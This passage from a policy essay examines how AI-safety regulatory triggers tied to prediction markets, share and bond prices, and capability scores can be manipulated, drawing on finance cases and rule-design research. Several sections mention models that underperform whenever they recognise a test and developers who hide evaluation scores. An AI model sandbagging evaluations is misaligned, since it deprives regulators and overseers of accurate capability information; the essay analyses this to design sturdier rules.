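This may explain much of the disagreement with Rhode and Strumpf, who studied heavily traded markets on famous elections and, in 2004, large, obvious price drops. A contract on an AI capability would probably be more like the markets on Manifold. A manipulator may also need to move the price only slightly, since a rise from 9 to 11 percent is enough to activate a 10 percent trigger.

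*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates elections in which a rich trader with a biased view bets against many smaller traders. The rich trader shifts the price roughly in proportion to her share of the market's money. The shift is temporary, but it lasts longer when other traders learn slowly or follow the price. The simulated traders keep receiving new but imperfect information about public opinion. Traders in a contract on an AI disaster would have no equivalent of a weekly poll, so they might take longer to correct a false price.

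Even a brief distortion can help a manipulator if it gets into the news. The October 2004 attack took an investment of about $20,000, and the *Wall Street Journal* and other outlets covered it. Rhode and Strumpf note that a full-page advertisement in the *Journal* would have cost $200,000.

Ibrahim and Zaki looked for this pattern on Polymarket in 2024 and 2025. They identified 44,976 price moves of at least five points that came with heavy one-sided trading. News articles quoted a market's odds about 33 percent more often in the days after such a move than in that market's ordinary weeks. A real event could have caused both the trading and the coverage, so this doesn't show that anyone manipulated the price. They found no reliable increase for technology markets.

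They also divided the cost of a five-point move by the chance that the press would quote the market within a week. The result was between $0.7 million and $1 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because the press rarely quotes markets that are cheap to move. A large AI company could easily afford this, and a misleading price in a newspaper might influence a minister even if no rule depended on it.

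### Markets that choose the policy

Hanson's more ambitious proposal is to use market prices to choose between policies. Suppose a regulator has to choose between licensing AI developers and auditing them. It opens one market on whether a serious accident will happen under licensing and another on whether one will happen under auditing, then adopts the policy with the lower market-estimated probability of an accident. It voids the other market and refunds the traders.

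The refund can reward a trader for misleading the regulator. Suppose the markets put the chance of avoiding an accident at 80 percent under licensing and 40 percent under audits. One trader knows that the true figures are 80 and 70 percent, and she doesn't care which policy is chosen. If she only corrects the audit price to 70 percent, the regulator still chooses licensing and she earns nothing. But if she also pushes the licensing price down to 69 percent, the regulator chooses audits, the riskier policy. Her false trade costs nothing because the licensing market is void, and with a *b* of $10,000 she expects to make about $1,800 on audits.

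Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this is a general problem when the decision-maker simply picks the option with the best price. Brown and McCormick (2026) stress in *Carroll Mechanisms* that it applies even to a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* attributes the opportunity for manipulation to the void markets, which have no financial effect on their traders. The manipulation is safest for whoever trades last, because if others have time to respond, someone can profit by moving the licensing price back to 80 percent.

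Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed choosing the policy partly at random. The regulator might follow the market 90 percent of the time and choose the other policy 10 percent of the time. It would divide each trader's gain or loss by the probability of the policy it chose, so trades on the unlikely policy would count ten times as much if that policy were chosen. The trader in the example would then expect to lose about $300 by distorting the licensing price. She would expect to make $1,800 by correcting the audit price, whichever policy the market favoured, so she would have no reason to distort prices.

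The regulator could choose the policy that looked worse only 1 percent of the time, but it would then have to multiply traders' gains and losses on that policy by 100. A trader who would otherwise risk $4,700 might need a deposit of $470,000, so few people would take part. Random choice also does little to stop a company that wants a particular policy. An expected trading loss of $300 won't deter a company if avoiding licences is worth millions to it.

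*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) argues that decision markets need people to screen the proposals. "Futarchy" is Hanson's name for government by such markets. The essay is about online organisations whose members own a tradable token. In its examples, a proposal passes if the token trades at least 2 percent higher on the assumption that the proposal passes than on the assumption that it fails. It describes five ways to exploit this rule:

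- A proposer asks for $1 million for useless work and props up the price by buying tokens at 4 cents more than they are worth. This pays unless other traders sell her 25 million tokens.
- A proposer promises useful work that would cost her $180,000, but does it only if propping up the price would cost more.
- Someone proposes a $600,000 campaign before an important detail is settled. The campaign loses $280,000 on average, but traders value the token as if the detail had turned out well, because that is when the proposal is likely to pass.
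- A proposer keeps the details vague. Sceptics think the proposal is probably bad but don't bet against it, in case the hidden details are good.
- A supplier asks for $500,000 for something worth $100,000 and threatens to damage the organisation if the proposal fails.

The threat would apply most directly to AI policy. If a developer credibly threatened to move its research abroad unless a rule was dropped, the market might correctly predict that the country would be better off giving in. The price would be accurate, but acting on it would reward the threat.

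The essay recommends enforceable contracts, random choice and letting outsiders bet against proposals. It also recommends that reviewers reject vague or threatening proposals, but concedes that they could abuse this power by passing their own bad proposals and blocking other people's. One reader replied that the danger is mostly theoretical, because traders would expect one successful raid to lead to more. They would therefore lower the token's price by much more than the immediate loss, and the proposal would fail. The response was that each new proposal still has to pass the same test, so one bad decision doesn't make the next more likely. A government could use its existing officials as reviewers, but it would then depend on the judgement of the people whose decisions the market was supposed to improve.

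### Tampering with the result, inside information and fake trades

A trader can also profit by changing how a contract pays out. Polymarket used the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine to settle bets on Russian advances. In November 2025, just as a contract on the town of Myrnohrad was due to settle, someone edited the map to show Russian forces advancing there. The institute removed the edit and acknowledged that it was unauthorised, but did not publicly explain the motive.

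Polymarket lets holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes. In March 2025 they settled a contract by voting that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although there was no agreement yet. One large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own guidance but refused to refund traders who lost money.

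AI contracts that settle on a public leaderboard can also be manipulated through the leaderboard. A company that tuned a model to please the leaderboard's voters, as Meta did with Llama 4, would also change who won the bets. No public evidence shows that anyone has gamed an AI leaderboard to change the outcome of a contract. If a trigger depended on the contract's price, a manipulator who could influence the leaderboard would not have to lose money on trades, because other traders would expect the false result and move the price themselves.

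Insider trading is better documented. In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the traders had inside information. OpenAI did confirm a separate case, in which it fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

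The sums can be much larger. US authorities have charged a Google security engineer with using inside information to make more than $1 million on bets about what people were searching for (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). A soldier has also been charged, accused of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026).

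Insider trading differs from manipulation because it usually makes the price more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted insiders for this reason. The people who know most about a dangerous capability, and can best correct a false price, work for the company that built it, and its rules bar them from trading. If they trade anyway, outsiders may leave because they expect to lose, and the price becomes easier to move. An employee who has bet on a late release also has a reason to cause a delay.

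Wash trading means trading with yourself, usually through several accounts, to make a market look busier than it is. The two sides cancel out, so the trader pays little more than the fees. New York newspapers accused political parties of wash trading more than a century ago. In 2025 researchers at Columbia University estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's trading volume over the previous three years looked like wash trading. One likely motive was the hope that Polymarket would reward active users with its own token.

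Wash trading, in which a trader trades with herself, can leave the price unchanged but makes it harder to tell which prices to trust. Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest that a regulator should rely only on busy markets with many traders. If a rule required only a minimum trading volume, a manipulator could meet it with wash trades and then move the price in a market with almost no other traders.

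## Share, bond and credit prices

The markets for shares and government bonds are far larger than any prediction market, so moving their prices usually costs much more. But these prices reflect many things besides AI, and a regulator would have to work out which part reflects danger from AI. No government appears to have proposed an AI trigger based on share or bond prices.

### Interest rates

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation, show what investors expect from AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer have a reason to borrow and spend now. People who expect AI to kill everyone also see little point in saving. Borrowers would therefore have to offer lenders more in both cases. In a standard formula,

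real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + *γ* × growth,

where *γ* measures how much people dislike having less to spend in some years than in others. With impatience of 1 percent and a *γ* of 1, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year gives an interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Forecasts differ in the details, but *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) similarly calculates a rate of about 35 percent once AI has raised growth to 30 percent.

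Actual long-term rates were far below this. The 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent in May 2023, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which treats low rates as evidence that transformative AI was not close. Chow and colleagues were more cautious, and thought that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

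Even if investors are right, a high interest rate would be a poor alarm. In the formula, ordinary growth with a 10 percent annual chance of extinction gives a rate of 13 percent, and so does 12 percent growth with no chance of extinction. It is also unclear who would correct a rate that was too low, since someone who bet correctly on extinction could not collect. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original argument, objected that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 percent or 10 percent.

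Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) challenges the link between growth and borrowing, because "economic growth" can mean more than one thing. Later evidence makes even the direction of the effect uncertain. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that counted as good news about the pace of AI progress, according to a crowdsourced forecast.

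In an earlier version covering releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple economic model to interpret the falls as a sign that investors now expected less growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* disputes that interpretation. PIMCO, a large bond investor, suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI could make people save more as a precaution and improve expectations about government finances. Both effects would lower rates even if investors expected faster growth.

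A regulator would therefore not know whether to use a rise or a fall as the trigger. An AI company could hardly move the market for US government debt, but central banks regularly change interest rates for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What Anthropic's shares can reveal

Shares in Anthropic have traded publicly since 19 November 2026. They rose above $111 that day, then settled at around $97 (Tangermann (2026), *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). The next day they were down about 10 percent, at $87.28, as technology shares fell generally (Reuters (2026), *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*).

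A share price depends on the profits investors expect to receive, and a dangerous capability can raise those profits because it is often useful to paying customers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists other complications, including competition from better AI and the chance that a government would nationalise the profits.

Shareholders also bear only part of the cost of a disaster, because they can't lose more than their investment. Reuters put Anthropic's market value at $1.2 trillion, so its shareholders would lose no more if the company caused $20 trillion of damage than if it caused $2 trillion. If investors learned of a new 1 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company, the shares should fall by only about 1 percent. That would be hard to notice in a share that had just fallen 10 percent in a day on doubts about the returns from AI spending.

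Index funds have to buy a company's shares once it joins their index, whatever they think of its prospects. Reuters cites an estimate that these funds could buy up to 30 percent of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year.

Tangermann notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The high valuation that followed doesn't show that investors thought the risk was small, because selling the shares would not protect them from a disaster that affected everyone.

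### When the price depends on the response

Suppose a regulator did find a share price that tracked danger well. Once traders knew the regulator would act on it, the price would also reflect what they expected the regulator to do.

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, explain the problem using the example of a board deciding whether to replace its chief executive. Suppose the company's shares are worth $80 under a decent chief executive and $60 under a bad one, and replacing a bad one would raise them to $80. If traders know that the chief executive is bad and expect the board to replace him, they will pay $80. But they would also pay $80 if he were decent, so the board can't tell from the price whether to act. If it keeps a bad chief executive, traders will have overpaid at $80. If traders pay $60 instead, the board will see that he is bad and replace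 him, and $60 will turn out to be too low.

The board can avoid this problem if it has good information of its own. If it can estimate the value under the current chief executive to within $8, its estimate will be at most $68 for the bad one and at least $72 for the decent one. If the price is $80 and its estimate is $65, the board can then tell that the chief executive is bad and that traders expect a replacement. If its estimates can be wrong by $15, an estimate of $70 fits both cases. In the model, the board's largest error has to be less than half the gain from acting, so less than $10 here. Even with errors slightly below that limit, the board may act too often.

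Bond and colleagues conclude that market prices are most useful to people who already have good information. A regulator therefore couldn't make up for weak capability tests by watching share prices. It might do better by following several securities at once, publishing what it knows, or setting up a prediction market on whether it will act.

The same problem would affect a rule that treated a rising share price as a sign of a breakthrough. Suppose restrictions take effect if a developer's shares close above $150, and the restrictions would cost shareholders $30 a share. A breakthrough makes the shares worth $160 without restrictions. Traders would be wrong to expect restrictions, because they would then pay only $130 and the rule wouldn't be triggered, but they would also be wrong to expect none, because they would then pay $160 and trigger it. In practice the shares might hover around $150,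 where a few small trades could decide whether the restrictions took effect.

When regulators act on share prices, they can also keep bad news out of them. A trader who discovers a serious flaw in a company's product would normally sell the shares and profit when they fell. But if a regulator sees the fall and makes the company fix the flaw, the shares may recover before she can profit. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in *Feedback Effects*, show that traders who expect this may trade less on bad news than on good news. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, similarly find that traders can have less incentive to use what they know when governments rely on prices. A regulator that uses prices to detect danger would then miss more problems.

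### Profiting from a harmful decision

A trader who knows nothing about a company can still make money if her trades lead someone to make a bad decision. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) models a company that looks at its own share price before deciding whether to invest in a project. A speculator may or may not know whether the project is good, and the company can't tell whether she knows.

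Suppose a company's existing business is worth $100 a share. A new project would add $30 or lose $20 with equal probability, so it is worth $5 on average, and the company will go ahead unless it learns something bad. If a well-informed speculator could steer the company away from the project when it would lose money, the shares would be worth $115 on average. Traders who think there is an even chance that she is well informed will therefore pay about $110.

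But this speculator knows that she has no information and that the shares are therefore worth only $105, which is one reason to sell. She borrows shares and keeps selling as the price falls, getting perhaps $104 on average. The company takes the falling price as a sign that the project is bad and cancels it, leaving the shares worth $100. She buys them back at that price, returns them to the lender and keeps $4 a share. The company has lost a project that was worth $5 a share on average.

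The speculator can't profit in the same way by buying shares, because if her buying persuaded the company to go ahead with a bad project, she would own part of a company that had just wasted its money. Selling works only if it makes the company cancel the project, which is more likely when the project's average value is small, its outcome is very uncertain and the company expects to learn a lot from the market.

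An automatic trigger could make this kind of attack easier. In Goldstein and Guembel's model, the speculator has to convince managers that the falling price contains real information. If a rule required a developer to stop work whenever its shares fell below a set price, the speculator would only have to push them below it. As in a prediction market, a rival might accept a trading loss to stop the developer's work.

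### Bank bonds that convert into shares

Financial economists have studied price triggers most closely in contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos. A CoCo is a loan to a bank that turns into shares when the bank weakens, so the bank no longer has to repay the loan and the lenders become part-owners. After the 2008 crisis, economists wanted banks to have more capital (money from shareholders, which absorbs losses) without having to raise it in a panic. Several proposed using the bank's share price as the trigger, because it often falls before the bank's accounts show trouble.

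Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, found that a trigger based on a bank's share price often leaves no single price on which traders can agree. Prescott (2011), in *Contingent Capital*, shows why with examples in which a bank has one share and owes bondholders $1. If the share price is $1.50 or less, the debt converts into new shares. Without conversion, the share is worth the bank's assets minus the $1 debt. With conversion, the old and new shares together are worth all the assets.

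The table applies these rules to two banks:

| Bank's assets | New shares for bondholders | Share price if traders expect no conversion | Share price if traders expect conversion | Which expectation comes true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.80 | 1 | $1.80 | $1.40 | Either |
| $2.40 | 1/2 | $1.40 | $1.60 | Neither |
| $2.80 | 2/3 | $1.80 | $1.68 | No conversion |
| $2.40 | 2/3 | $1.40 | $1.44 | Conversion |

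In the first row, conversion hurts the original shareholder. If traders expect conversion, the price falls to $1.40 and conversion happens, although the bank would have been fine at $1.80. In the second row, conversion helps the shareholder, and for the same reason as in the breakthrough example, the price can't settle. The ratio of two-thirds works because the share is worth exactly $1.50 at the trigger point with or without conversion. Prescott warns that a real bank would struggle to get this ratio right as conditions changed.

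In the first row, bondholders also have a reason to force conversion, because it would turn their $1 claim into a share worth $1.40. They could do this by selling the bank's shares short to push the price down to $1.50. Critics call this a death spiral.

Later work made the first problem look less serious. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, identified an error in Sundaresan and Wang's published proof and showed that there can be a single price even when conversion hurts shareholders. As they note, Paul Glasserman and Behzad Nouri had independently shown this for a more general class of cases. In these models, people trade continuously and the price falls gradually as conversion becomes more likely, so it can't suddenly drop past the trigger just because traders have changed their minds. These results don't help when conversion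 benefits shareholders, and real prices do jump, for example when markets open after overnight news.

*An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) tested price triggers on 424 students in 34 laboratory sessions. Ten traders had 110 seconds to buy and sell an asset worth between $2 and $8. Conversion, which raised or lowered the asset's value by $2, was supposed to happen if the asset was worth less than $5. In some sessions it happened automatically when the median price was below $5. In others, students playing regulators looked at the price and decided whether to convert.

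Both methods often failed when the true value was within 60 cents of the threshold:

- The automatic rule missed 58 percent of the conversions that should have happened just below $5 when conversion raised the value. When conversion lowered the value, it wrongly converted 67 percent of the time just above $5.
- The regulators missed 34 percent just below the threshold and wrongly converted 50 percent of the time just above it when conversion raised the value. When conversion lowered the value, they wrongly converted 45 percent of the time just above the threshold.

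Errors were much rarer further from the threshold. In some sessions, Davis and colleagues added a prediction market on whether the regulators would convert, a remedy that Bond and colleagues had suggested. This made asset prices more accurate but didn't reduce errors just above $5. When conversion raised the asset's value, the prediction market put the chance of conversion in that range at 52 percent, so the regulators learned almost nothing from it.

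In a second experiment, by Davis and Prescott (2017), regulators made fewer errors than the automatic rule when conversion hurt shareholders, and more when it helped them. Relying on a regulator's own information also caused problems. In one version, regulators had a 50 percent chance of learning the asset's true value. Traders tended to assume that the regulators always knew it, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds*, and this led to frequent errors when they didn't. The participants were students trading a very simple asset, so the exact error rates may not carry over to real markets.

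Banks have issued many of these bonds, but as of 2018 every one used an accounting ratio as its trigger. International banking rules encouraged this by setting a minimum ratio for conversion. The rules also require that authorities be able to impose losses on bondholders if a bank is about to fail. Short sellers can't change an accounting ratio by selling shares, but accounts can be badly out of date. The Cleveland Fed notes that US commercial banks that failed in the financial crisis lost around 25 percent of their assets on average, although their accounts typically still showed positive capital when regulators closed them.

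Credit Suisse showed the same weakness in March 2023. Its main capital ratio had been about 14 percent at the end of 2022, and the highest trigger in its bonds was 7 percent. The bank still needed a government-backed rescue after customers withdrew their money. The Swiss regulator used its discretion to wipe out about 16 billion francs of the bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the order unlawful, and the regulator appealed. An AI regulator that kept a similar power for cases its indicator missed might also have to defend using it in court.

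### The VIX and Hovnanian

Sometimes a payout depends on a few trades or one small event, as LIBOR depended on a few banks' answers, so a manipulator doesn't always need to move a large market.

The VIX index estimates how much US share prices will move over the next 30 days. Cboe, the exchange company that publishes it, calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500. Traders also trade contracts on the VIX, which settle at a value calculated from a single morning auction of S&P 500 options. The formula gives more weight to options that pay out only after a very large fall. An option that pays if the S&P 500 falls by more than half counts about four times as much, per dollar of its price, as one at the current level. Few people trade the options that require a very large fall, so a fairly small order can move their prices.

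John Griffin and Amin Shams reported in *Manipulation in the VIX?* (2018) that trading in S&P 500 options jumped at the time of the VIX settlement auction. The jump was concentrated in options used to calculate the settlement value, and was larger for those that affected it more. Similar options that were not used in the calculation showed no such jump. One would expect this pattern if traders were buying options at a loss to make a larger gain on VIX contracts.

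Cboe rejected the accusation. A trader whose VIX contracts were about to expire could innocently buy the options in the formula at settlement to keep the same protection. Griffin and Shams considered such hedging but thought manipulation fitted the evidence better. Atanu Saha, Burton Malkiel and Alex Rinaudo disagreed in a 2019 paper, finding the settlement values consistent with normal market forces. Hedging and manipulation would both produce heavy trading in the same options at the same time, so investigators would need to know who placed the orders and what else they owned.

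The intention was much clearer in the case of Hovnanian, an American housebuilder. GSO, an investment business owned by Blackstone, had bought credit default swaps on Hovnanian's debt. These contracts pay out if a company fails to meet its obligations, and their price is often a guide to the company's financial health. GSO offered Hovnanian cheap financing under a deal in which Hovnanian would deliberately miss an interest payment on bonds held by its own subsidiary.

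The missed payment was only about $1 million, and Hovnanian could easily afford it, but missing it could have triggered payouts on all the swaps. The deal also included new long-term bonds with a low interest rate, whose low market price would have increased the payouts. Solus, a fund that had sold swaps, sued in January 2018 but failed to get an injunction. In April the US derivatives regulator warned that manufactured defaults might amount to market manipulation. Hovnanian missed the payment on 1 May, but GSO and Solus settled their dispute at the end of the month, and Hovnanian paid before the grace period ran out, so the swaps never paid out.

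In 2019 the industry's trade association, ISDA, changed the standard contract. A missed payment now triggers a payout only if it results from, or leads to, a decline in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. This would have excluded Hovnanian's plan, because the company had the money to pay. But the new test takes more judgement than checking whether a payment arrived, and the committee that rules on disputed cases consists of banks and investment firms, many of which trade the swaps themselves.

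## Shaping the rule so that it is harder to exploit

ISDA rewrote its contract only after Hovnanian had tried to exploit it. Whoever writes an AI trigger can fix some of its weaknesses in advance, because much of the temptation to distort an indicator comes from how the rule uses it.

### Replacing the cliff with a slope

In the falsification model, hiding *m* points costs a developer 2*m*² million dollars. Getting its reported score just below 50 saves it $200 million, so it will hide up to 10 points. If the regulator instead phases in the same safeguards evenly between 40 and 60, each point adds $10 million to the developer's safeguard costs. The developer then gains most by hiding 2.5 points, which costs $12.5 million and saves $25 million.

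More developers cheat under this rule, because almost every developer with a true score between 40 and 60 gains by hiding something. But each hides so little that their total spending on distortion falls by more than 60 percent if true scores are evenly spread.

Britain made a similar change to its tax on house purchases. Until December 2014, a buyer who paid just over £250,000 owed 3 percent of the whole price instead of 1 percent, so one extra pound on the price added about £5,000 in tax. Sales bunched just below £250,000. The government then applied the higher rates only to the part of the price above each threshold, which removed the jump in tax.

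A slope still favors developers who are good at gaming. One whose *c* is $0.5 million would hide 10 points, and one whose *c* is $8 million would hide about 0.6. Safeguards also tend to come in large units, so four stages of $50 million each, 5 points apart, would be more practical. If every developer's *c* were $2 million, each would hide just enough to drop one stage, and the regulator could allow for this by starting each stage 5 points lower.

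Mehta recommends gradual escalation for AI, borrowing from the Basel rules on how much capital banks must hold. How strong a developer's safeguards must be would depend partly on a model's training compute multiplied by scores for its autonomy and reach. A powerful model with almost no reach would then score close to zero, so he closes this loophole by setting a minimum reach score for very capable models. He would also require stronger safeguards for models that have had little expert testing, so that a developer can't avoid safeguards by testing less.

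Banks have gamed the Basel rules by choosing convenient assumptions when they calculate how risky their assets are. Regulators responded by setting a floor, so the figure a bank uses can now be no lower than 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta wants standard tables to play the same role for AI. Nobody has tried his scheme, and he concedes that AI capability is harder to verify than bank capital.

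### Combining several indicators

A regulator can also make the response depend on more than one indicator. Each indicator in the table is assumed to have a 10 percent chance of missing a real danger because someone has suppressed it and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and to fail independently of the others.

| Rule | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 10% | 5% |
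| Either of two fires | 1% | 9.75% |
| Both of two must fire | 19% | 0.25% |
| Any of three fires | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must fire | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must fire | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring two out of three indicators reduces both kinds of error compared with relying on one. The other rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

The way a rule combines indicators also affects who can exploit it most easily. If two indicators must both fire, a developer that wants to avoid the response has to suppress only one. Nvidia exploited such a rule by slowing the A800's connection to other chips while leaving its performance unchanged. If either indicator is enough, a rival that wants a false alarm has to inflate only one. Abaluck suggests summarising several forecast risks by the highest of them, which lets any one forecast trigger the response. This rule would rarely miss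 a disaster that the evaluators had foreseen, but one exaggerated forecast could stop a developer's work.

These miss rates depend heavily on the indicators being independent. Suppose half of each indicator's 10 percent miss rate comes from the company deciding to suppress everything at once. The two-out-of-three rule then misses 5.8 percent of real dangers instead of 2.8, and the "either of two" rule misses 5.3 percent instead of 1. Adding more of the company's own figures cannot bring the rate below 5 percent. If the company always suppresses either all its figures or none, every rule in the table misses 10 percent, the same as a single indicator.

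A model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test could score too low on several tests at once, even if different organisations ran them. A rule is therefore harder to exploit if it combines different kinds of evidence, such as a capability test, a cloud provider's records and reports of what the model has done in ordinary use.

### Giving less weight to data that people can manipulate

Frankel and Kartik use their model of unequal gaming ability to work out how strongly a regulator should react to a score that developers can distort. In AI terms, the regulator sets the strength of safeguards according to a reported danger score. If nobody gamed the score, the regulator would do best to match it exactly, raising safeguards by one unit for every point.

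In their worked example, true values and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. If the regulator matched safeguards exactly to the score, it would encourage so much gaming that its average squared error would be as large as if it had ignored the scores. A regulator who kept re-estimating how strongly the scores predict true values would settle on raising safeguards by 0.68 units per point, which cuts the error to about 32 percent of that level. Raising them by only 0.59 units per point cuts it further, to about 29 percent. Reacting slightly less than the data seem to justify does little harm, and it makes the scores more accurate by discouraging gaming.

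The regulator has to commit to the lower weight. Once developers game less, the scores become informative enough to justify a weight of 0.74, but a regulator who raised it to that level would soon bring the gaming back. Setting the lower weight in a published regulation would make it harder to raise.

The improvement from 32 to 29 percent is small, but it can be much larger if the developers with the most to hide are also the best at hiding it. The result assumes safeguards rise in a straight line with the score, developers differ in gaming ability, and the regulator cares only about setting safeguards accurately. If gaming ability itself mattered enough to the regulator, the regulator could be right to react more strongly to the score instead.

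*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends this reasoning to several indicators that an intermediary combines into one score. The best score gives some indicators less weight than their accuracy seems to deserve, to discourage people from distorting them, and gives others more, so that the total is right on average. The intermediary shows the decision-maker only the total, because a decision-maker who saw the separate indicators would go back to giving each one its full weight. An AI regulator could copy this by having a separate office calculate a single rating for the officials who decide, though those officials would know less about why a model was dangerous.

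The important factor is again how much people differ in their ability to distort an indicator. In one of Ball's examples, two indicators are equally accurate, but this ability varies twice as much for the second. His formulas give best weights of about 0.35 and 0.27, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 for someone who sees both indicators. The resulting gain in accuracy is negligible. Ball, too, considers only linear rules, and he assumes that the ability to distort is unrelated to quality.

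Some practical evidence supports designing rules to account for manipulation in advance. Ball cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which such a rule did better than one that ignored manipulation.

### Tests designed with cheating in mind

Pass-or-fail tests need a different approach. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test for a regulator who knows that people can secretly falsify its inputs. One of the paper's examples is the kind of software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. The best test sets a stricter standard than the regulator wants and lets the makers of acceptable products cheat to meet it.

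For example, suppose a regulator wants to exempt AI models with danger scores up to 50, an exemption is worth $200 million to a developer, and hiding each point costs $8 million. If the regulator sets the cut-off at 25, developers whose models have true scores between 25 and 50 will pay to get down to it. Above 50, cheating costs more than the exemption is worth. The regulator therefore exempts exactly the models it wanted to exempt, although many of the reported scores are false.

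When cheating is cheaper, no cut-off is strict enough. If an exemption is worth $200 million and each point costs $2 million to fake, even a model with a true score of 90 could profitably reach zero, for $180 million. The best test sets the cut-off at zero but randomly exempts some of the models that fail it, with a lower chance for higher scores. A model that honestly scores 70 gets a 30 percent chance of exemption, worth $60 million on average. Its developer would also gain $60 million by faking a zero, so it has no reason to cheat. Provided that developers who gain equally from cheating and honesty do what suits the regulator, those with acceptable models fake a zero and are all exempt. If the dangerous models' scores are evenly spread between 50 and 100, a quarter of those models are also exempt, compared with all of them if there were no random exemptions.

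This result assumes that one large lie costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it. The squared costs in the falsification model violate this assumption, because hiding 10 points at once costs twice as much as hiding 5 points twice. A government also seems unlikely to exempt dangerous AI models by lottery. The more useful lesson is how much a regulator loses when cheating costs little. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that technology for detecting falsification helps most in that case, and that a test can't be useful without it if cheating costs nothing.

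### Margins, averages, random tests and overrides

A safety margin is the simplest protection. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds in a basic model that a decision-maker whose test is being gamed can benefit from making it harder than the true standard, but not from making it easier. As in the falsification model, this disadvantages honest developers of safe models because others cheat.

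For AI, the margin also has to cover progress between tests. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 3.2-fold in six months. A regulator who tested every six months and wanted safeguards ready by the time models reached a 100-hour horizon would have to set the threshold at about 32 hours, and lower still to allow for gaming.

Averaging over time makes a single false reading less useful. If a rule uses the average of three monthly scores, a developer that can distort only one of them must hide 15 points to lower the average by 5. In the falsification model, this raises the cost from $50 million to $450 million. However, averaging does not help against a developer that cheats every month, and it delays the trigger. At the current rate of progress, a model's time horizon would be about a third longer than the average over the past three months.

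Mehta therefore wants averages to set the normal level of safeguards, while a single alarming result on an agreed test could tighten them at once. He would also tighten requirements when capabilities across the industry were rising quickly and loosen them when progress slowed. A moving threshold would make it harder for developers to time their releases around it, but also harder for them to plan.

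Choosing tests at random makes it harder for developers to prepare for specific ones. Suppose a regulator has ten kinds of task and picks three at random for each model, and a developer has found a way to fake a poor result on five of the ten. There is only about an 8 percent chance that all three will be among those five. To reliably fake the results, the developer would have to prepare for nearly all ten, which costs more and involves more staff. But random selection makes results harder to compare over time, and it won't stop a model that recognises tests in general and underperforms on all of them.

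The case for making the decision itself random is less clear. Ball finds that adding randomness to his scores doesn't improve them. Frankel and Kartik cite a paper by Braverman and Garg that argues for random decisions in pass-or-fail cases, where randomness can improve accuracy and reduce the resources spent on manipulation.

An expiry date can apply to a test result or to the whole rule. Results should expire quickly, because a developer may give a model new tools or more training after the test. Mehta proposes that the rule should expire too unless the legislature renews it, partly so that a government that abused its powers could not keep them by default. This would force legislators to revisit an outdated compute threshold. But opponents could time their lobbying to the expiry date, and a deadlocked legislature could let a useful rule lapse.

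Requiring officials to confirm an alarm before responding works like adding a second indicator under the "both must fire" rule. If officials wrongly reject 10 percent of justified alarms, missed alarms rise from 10 to 19 percent. Letting officials act without an alarm works like the "either fires" rule. In the laboratory experiments on bank bonds, human regulators did better than the automatic rule in some conditions and worse in others, so there is no strong case for relying entirely on either.

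Mehta's compromise comes from banking. Supervisors deciding how much extra capital banks must hold have to respond publicly to a standard measure of how fast credit is growing, but they don't have to follow it. An AI regulator could similarly be required to explain publicly why it had ignored a trigger. This would leave room for judgement but make it harder for the regulator to grant favours quietly.

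### Secret criteria and the US release controls of 2026

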